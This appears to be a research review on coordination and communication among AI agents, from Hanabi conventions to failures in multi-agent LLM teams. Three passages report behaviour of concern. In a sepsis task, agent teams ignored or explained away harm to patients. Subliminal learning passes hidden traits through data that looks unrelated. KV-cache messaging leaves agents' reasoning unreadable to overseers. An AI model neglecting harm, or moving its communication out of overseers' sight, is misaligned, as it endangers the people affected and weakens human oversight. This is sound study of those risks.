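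Ordinary self-play agents scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely lowered the self-play score. Agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable reached 22.07 in cross-play. With the prediction task but without other-play, agents scored 17.65, so other-play accounts for only part of the improvement.

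Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second.

Relabelling eliminates only the codes that depend on telling the colours apart. One other-play agent used a hint about *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change this code. In Lewis's two-state game, other-play can't favour one code over another, because swapping the lanterns leaves the game unchanged and every code scores ½ against a randomly relabelled partner.

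Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that incompatible solutions can also tie for the best other-play score, so separate agents may choose different ones. A tie-breaking rule solves this, but they concluded that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

The usual test pairs agents from separate runs of the same software, which could make them more alike than agents built independently. Wolski and colleagues checked this by training other-play agents with 11 versions of the software in another cooperative card game, Yokai. Pairs of agents from different versions scored 4.85, and pairs from different runs of one version scored 4.89. The check covers only one game and one method, but it suggests the usual test is not misleading.

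### Off-belief learning

In off-belief learning, an agent reads its partner's past acts as if they came from a fixed, known policy π₀. It plans ahead on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If h is what the agent has seen and done so far, its expected payoff is

V(h) = Σ P(τ | h, π₀) · V(τ; π₁),

where the sum runs over every full history τ that fits h, including the facts hidden from the agent. P(τ | h, π₀) is the probability of that history if everyone had followed π₀, and V(τ; π₁) is the payoff to expect from there if everyone follows π₁.

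The simplest π₀ is a policy of acting at random. A random Alice would turn on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so by Bayes' rule Bob learns nothing from the light. If she removes the barrier, he sees the pet, whatever her reasons. Alice can therefore rely on removing the barrier but not on the light, and in the experiment the off-belief learners earned 5 with every partner. An agent that only prepared for a random partner would expect Bob to guess at random, so it would end the game for a reward of 1. In Hanabi, a card hinted to be green is green, whoever gave the hint. A first-level off-belief learner uses that fact but doesn't infer that the card is playable.

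Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ if how consistently agents choose the best act is fixed, so separate runs should reach the same policy. Researchers can then train again with π₁ as the new π₀. The resulting level-2 agent interprets hints as if they came from a level-1 agent. Because a level-1 agent gives hints for a good reason, hints again carry meanings beyond the literal one, but these meanings are the same in every run. The levels resemble the alternating speakers and listeners of the rational speech act model.

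The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human-like bot had learned by imitating games that people played online.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

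In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues later built stronger stand-ins for human players. For the two-player game, they trained programs to imitate about 100,000 human games, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from human play. These stand-ins scored 22.76 when playing with each other. Agents trained with off-belief learning scored 21.04 with the stand-ins, compared with 13.91 for other-play and 10.16 for ordinary self-play.

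Other methods train an agent with many different partners instead of steering it away from arbitrary codes. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) draws this distinction. One such method scored 14.01 with the same stand-ins, despite training against 144 saved versions of other agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block some of a game's states so that an agent meets many kinds of imperfect partner, and they report good results with human partners.

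### Setting up a code on meeting

Partners can also set up a code when they meet, as Revere and Conant did. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) trained agents to do this. A teacher and a student see three numbers one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. The teacher alone then sees one of the numbers again and sends a final symbol, and the student has to name the number.

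With ordinary training, agents were always right in self-play but only 39 per cent of the time with strangers, when guessing would give 33. They had fixed a code during training and had no use for the lesson at the start of each game. Cope and Schoots tried two ways of making fixed codes useless:

- *Channel permutation* shuffles the symbols before each game. Every A that the teacher sends might arrive as a D for the whole game, so the student has to learn the code from the lesson.
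- *Message mutation* replaces single symbols at random during the lesson. The teacher then has to keep track of what the student actually received.

Students paired with partners they had not trained with were right 96 per cent of the time after training with permutation, and 98 per cent after training with 30 per cent of the symbols mutated. When every symbol mutated, accuracy fell to 49 per cent, because the teachers never learned to make up a code. Cope and Schoots point out that permuting all the symbols is a form of other-play. It could not work in Lewis's game, but it works here because teacher and student see the same numbers during the lesson and can tie the symbols to them.

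Cope and Schoots also tightened the definitions of signalling and listening. The earlier definition of listening compares a message with silence. Under their definition, an agent listens *with sensitivity s* if it acts differently after the message than it would have after at least s other messages. Suppose a student responds one way to D and another way to the other four symbols. Its sensitivity is 4 when it receives D but only 1 when it receives any other symbol.

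For senders, let V be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and W some part of it. A message m signals W if

P(m | V) ≠ P(m | V without W),

so W has to make a difference even to someone who knows the rest. This distinguishes a teacher whose final symbol depends on the lesson from one that always uses the same symbol for the same number. Given random codes to follow, teachers trained with permutation ignored them and kept to their own. Their students did all the adapting. Teachers trained with mutation mostly followed the new code.

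### What a readable code gives up

A code that strangers can read cannot rely on meanings that only partners know. In the pet game, the readable signal conveys the full bit but lowers the score by 5. In Hanabi, a readable signal usually conveys less information. Bard and colleagues compare two hand-written Hanabi programs. FireFlower uses conventions like those of human players, while WTFWThat uses a code that would baffle a newcomer. A WTFWThat player turns facts about each of the other hands into numbers, adds them up, and gives a hint that stands for the total. Each receiver can see every hand but its own, so it subtracts the numbers for the other receivers' hands and uses the remainder to learn about its own cards.

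| Players | FireFlower | WTFWThat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.56 | 19.45 |
| 3 | 21.05 | 24.20 |
| 4 | 21.78 | 24.83 |

The private code scores about three points higher than FireFlower with three or four players, where one hint informs several receivers at once. With two players it scores lower. The comparison is rough because FireFlower was designed to achieve perfect games rather than a high average.

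With off-belief learning at level 1, agents use literal content alone and score about 21 points. Level 4 adds the other three points and loses almost nothing in cross-play. However, those cross-play partners were trained by the same method from the same π₀, so the result doesn't show that the trade-off has gone. With the human-like bot, the score was only 16.76. A code is readable only to some group of partners, and the more varied the group, the fewer non-literal meanings a sender can rely on.

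### Language models as strangers

Language models can disagree on which code is natural, even though they have learned from much of the same text. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with the pet game. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either code, then turned the light on for the cat. Playing Bob, GPT-5.2 called "light on" for the dog "the natural convention". Models that wrote programs for the game also disagreed. Many matched cat with "on" because each came first in its pair, but others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so matched cat with "off". Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

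When playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75 per cent of the time. When told that Bob was a copy of itself, it removed the barrier about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever pet it saw. Two much smaller models nearly always made the safe choice in the original game. When both players received a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the barrier. In games where the players could have set up a code as they went along, the same instruction made them too cautious to try.

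*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in full games of Hanabi. The best scored about 15 to 18 when teamed with copies of themselves. Mixed teams did not show the collapse in scores seen when self-play agents are mixed. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with its own copies and o4-mini 11.3, and teams that combined them scored in between. This suggests that the models lost points more through weak play than through private codes, although only one pair of models was tested. With Dizdarević and colleagues' stand-ins for human players, DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43 in two-player games, and 9.91 when its instructions described the conventions that the human players used.

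Newer models do much better when they write a program to play the game and test it before using it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to do this. They asked the models to aim for high scores with strangers, but the models could test their programs only in self-play. Each run started from scratch, with differently worded instructions.

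In Overcooked V2, a game in which cooks share a kitchen, the programs beat the earlier methods in cross-play on all six layouts. In one layout where the cooks have to settle on a convention during the game, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218 in cross-play, while the best earlier method in the main comparison scored 23. In one version of Yokai, the programs scored 6.9 and pairs of people scored 5.7.

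Chirra and colleagues added a partner for Hanabi called the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a written set of conventions popular with human players. Some models received the same written conventions.

| Two-player agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
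| Claude Fable 5.1 with the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid is a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the conventions. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot scores with itself (21.05). The trade-off between private and readable codes nearly disappears in this case, because both sides draw on the same written conventions, which substitute for training together. Off-belief learning, which didn't use the written conventions, did well with the human stand-ins but badly with the bot, so a good score with one human-like partner doesn't guarantee a good score with another.

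Hayler and colleagues found that programs by older models coordinated poorly, but those models wrote each program in one go. Chirra and colleagues report that repeated testing matters, and that weaker models do worse even with it. The models may have already known the games, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts on which its programs beat the earlier methods, and the programs also worked well together in two new layouts. None of these programs has yet played with people.

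## Messages between language-model agents

Agents built on language models share a vocabulary from the start, so they don't have to find a code by trial and error. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 disagreed about whether a light should stand for a cat or a dog, but neither would misread the word "cat". The receiver may still not do what the sender intended if the sender leaves out a fact the receiver needs, or if the receiver interprets the words using different background knowledge or ignores them.

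Developers often give several copies of a model separate roles, such as manager, programmer and tester. Each agent works from its own *context*, the text available to its model. One agent's instructions and reasoning reach another only through a message or a shared file. The sender therefore has to judge what the receiver doesn't already know, and people often misjudge this too.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

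In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in the logs of seven systems built on large language models (LLMs), which did programming, mathematics and general computer tasks. Working without a prepared list of failures, six experts read 150 logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong. They grouped these problems into 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled logs independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round until they agreed closely. Finally, OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 logs.

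The systems failed at between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. The percentages for the 14 kinds add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of the logs. About a third of the failures occurred between agents:

| Failure between agents | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Acting in a way that doesn't match one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
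| Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

Agents failed to ask for clarification more than twice as often as they withheld information and ignored input combined. But a single breakdown in communication can involve more than one of these failures. In one log, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username had to take. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues present this as withheld information, although either agent could have prevented the failed logins.

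Sender and receiver failures can also look the same from outside. An agent that acts without some fact may never have received it, may have ignored it, or may have lost it from its context. The labels are imperfect too. When the researchers compared o1's labels with the human experts', the experts had not marked about one in six of the failures o1 reported, and o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures they had marked. A share as small as 0.85 per cent is therefore only a rough estimate.

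Cemri and colleagues conclude that agents are poor at working out what other agents need to know, and that standard message formats won't fix this. They studied models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but agents still ignore input. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could consult stronger models, this was one of the two main errors in failed runs. On software tasks, it was especially common when the agent didn't decide for itself when to get advice.

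Withholding information is not always a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and points out that the same act can be loyal to one person and fail another. For example, a buyer's agent is doing its job when it doesn't tell the seller's agent the most the buyer would pay.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) combines accounts from nine fields into a list of eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding. Eight mainly create a gap between the meaning the sender intended and the one the receiver reconstructs. Two mainly widen an existing gap, and one determines whether anybody notices and repairs it.

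Some misunderstandings between agents also occur in human conversation. The wording may allow a reading the sender did not intend, which Abbaschian calls *encoding ambiguity*. In *pragmatic inference failure*, the receiver infers something the sender did not mean because the two assume different things about the situation. A receiver may also understand the words but mistake a question for an order, and either side may overestimate how much knowledge they share.

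Abbaschian models communication as eight stages, each of which, like a noisy channel, turns an input into an output with certain probabilities. Each mechanism disturbs one of these stages. Unlike Shannon's theory, the model doesn't assume that sender and receiver use known, fixed rules.

An invented example shows how ordinary errors can add up. A head of state tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more serious reading. The ministry's assistant mistakes the letter, which was closer to a question, for an order and summarises it for the minister. The minister sees no hedging in the summary and concludes that the matter is urgent.

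The letter doesn't show that the assistant chose between two readings, so a later reader can't recover the ambiguity from it and would have to ask the head of state. Abbaschian cites research finding that people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and other research finding that they do so less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

The taxonomy is a synthesis of earlier work rather than an experiment, and it covers only exchanges between two parties, so it does not estimate how often errors build up along a chain of agents. It includes a coding manual, so other researchers can test whether they assign the same mechanisms to the same conversations.

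### Numbers as messages

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, had agents send only numbers instead of using a shared language. Two copies of the same model played one of four games in which each player either cooperates or doesn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The researchers told each agent that it was cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew the other's personality. They used four models and ran 26,880 games, some with one round and some with ten.

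Before choosing, the agents exchanged plain-English messages, numbers or nothing. Each numerical message was ten numbers of up to three digits. In one condition, the instructions said the numbers were a message to the other player but gave them no meaning. In a second, the instructions asked only for random numbers. In a third, a computer program inserted pseudo-random numbers in place of the agents' own.

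When the instructions called the numbers a message, all four models mostly reused a few numbers from the payoffs. In a game called Snowdrift, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who lets the other do all the work gets 5. In 18 of 50 runs with GPT-4o, the cooperative agent sent a row of 3s and cooperated, while the selfish agent answered with a row of 5s and did not cooperate. Most of the exchanges were harder to interpret.

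Buscemi and colleagues tested whether receivers used the numbers by measuring the mutual information between an agent's choice and the most common number in the message it had received. They shuffled the messages among runs to see how much mutual information would appear by chance, and ran the test separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. The table shows how many combinations had a statistically significant link.

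| Source of the numbers | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sending a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Computer program | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each cell. The agents' choices were therefore related to numbers that agents had produced, even when the instructions did not present them as a message, but not to numbers the program had produced.

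This is weaker evidence of listening than it looks, because the second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own. Those numbers could have influenced both the second agent's reply and the first agent's later choice, in which case the reply and the choice would be related even if the first agent ignored the reply. The program's numbers can't produce such a link, since they don't depend on what either agent does. The second agent's choices are better evidence, because it received the message before it did anything. Swapping messages between games would show whether each agent acts on the messages it receives.

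The effect on play differed from model to model. These are some of the largest differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Model and pair | Cooperation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both selfish, one round | 14% with English | 0% without messages |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish, one round | 53% with decimal numbers as messages | 2% with English |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish, last of ten rounds | 18% with English | 96% with numbers of any kind |
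| Mistral Large, both cooperative, one round | 59% with the program's numbers | 95% in all other conditions |

Oddly, Mistral Large agents cooperated much less when they saw random numbers, even though which numbers they saw had no detectable effect on their choices.

### When checking is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent used the same model. Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers could not message one another.

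In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so to catch 95 per cent the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone comes to $1,080 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

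Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of the sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most about 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the other.

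Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in emergencies. They had another model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. Some agents never saw the problem because they tested only their own part. Others saw it but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

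If every agent stays within its assigned role, nobody is responsible for the whole program. Staying in role is still often sensible, because an agent that changes other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. More communication did not reliably help. Adding reviewers made little difference, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some of the models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

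In the most successful remedy, the manager put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows how much larger a share of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did, in percentage points averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after allowing for whether anybody tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

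| Arrangement | Gain | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting an agent to check the program and act on what it found. The document hardly changed how often agents did this. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document instead made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

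The model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The explanation also worked less well for the news task, where Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

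### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that don't mention it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the *teacher*, to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
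2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that in one of the original tests, students named the teacher's favourite animal, the owl, over 60 per cent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 per cent. The original team found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights. They also showed mathematically that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output can make it more like the other in unrelated ways.

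A teacher that only follows an instruction has the same weights as the student, so its effect on the student needs a slightly different explanation. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction works much like a fixed pattern added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns a similar pattern by imitating the teacher's numbers.

By the biologists' definitions, the teacher's numbers are neither a signal nor a cue, because the teacher has not learned to advertise its preference and the student has not learned to look for one. It is also unclear how much of the preference the student acquires, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student trained by an owl-loving teacher may have acquired a liking for owls or just a tendency to mention them.

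Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the opening instructions. Students trained under Qwen's usual instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same instructions, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. With no opening instructions, the figure was only 12.9 per cent.

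Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights, so LoRA isn't always necessary. They also found it, though usually much weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data or designs. The table shows how often a student favoured the target animal more than *every* comparison student did, and how large the increase typically was when this happened.

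| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

All rows but the last come from a family of models called Pythia. Tang and colleagues tested what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping the frequency of each number the same. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family, OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers from a larger model, the effect mostly disappeared. The feature of the data that carries the preference may therefore depend on the model.

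Tang and colleagues also separated the ability to pass on a preference from the ability to pick one up, by pairing versions of a model saved at different points in its training. When students learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities, models could pass on a preference after 2,000 training steps but could pick one up only after about 4,000. If a preference fails to pass between two copies of a model, that alone doesn't show whether the teacher or the student is responsible.

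*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student may acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so tests for the teacher's trait alone can miss the transfer. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait passed down chains of models faded only slowly, provided it had reached the first student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge gives to a student's answers, but detected no transfer when the judge ran on a different model.

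### Sending internal states instead of words

A language model computes far more than it outputs as text. While generating text, it keeps a *KV cache* of intermediate results for the words it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Some researchers have agents pass this cache to one another instead of writing messages.

The best-known system is LatentMAS, introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). As *SkillMem* (2026) explains, each agent reasons by feeding its internal states back into itself without turning them into words, then passes its cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes an answer. *Latent Collaboration* reports that this needs no extra training and is more accurate and faster than exchanging text.

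Passing a cache directly works only if the agents' models have the same design, as *KVMARK* (2026) notes, whereas text works between any two models. Researchers can train a translator between the caches of different models. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), such a translator did better than both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 comparisons when the receiver didn't have the sender's context. However, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which internal states did as well as text but never better.

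A cache may contain plenty of information that the receiver can't use. *LatentLens* (2026) warns that a sender's internal state can encode the right information but still be a poor input for the receiver. *Draft-KV* (2026) calls this the *information-use gap* and examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it is sent.

Zhang and Emu answered that question for LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache the sender had produced for a different problem. They tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on school arithmetic and harder competition problems. The table splits the change in accuracy, in percentage points, into the part that a cache for the wrong problem also produced and the part that required the right one.

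| Model and problems | Total change | With a cache for the wrong problem | Added by the right cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, arithmetic | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Larger, arithmetic | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Smaller, competition | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Larger, competition | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On arithmetic, the cache seems to make almost no difference for the smaller model because two larger effects nearly cancel out. On competition problems, more than half of each improvement appeared even when the cache was about something else, so the extra computation may have helped regardless of content. These figures are imprecise because the competition tests used only 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger.

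Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce its own cache with the same amount of computation. For the smaller model on arithmetic, this worked about as well as using another agent's cache. For the larger model on competition problems, the other agent's cache was 10 points better, although the true difference could be anywhere from 2.5 to 20 points.

Sending more of the cache doesn't necessarily help. *KVMARK* describes a method in which agents send only 10 to 20 per cent of the cache's positions. Zhang and Emu report that compressed caches can match or outperform complete ones on several tests.

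Caches also make it harder for people to see what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues' experts could trace the failed logins to a missing detail because the agents had written to each other in English. In LatentMAS, people can read only the last agent's answer.
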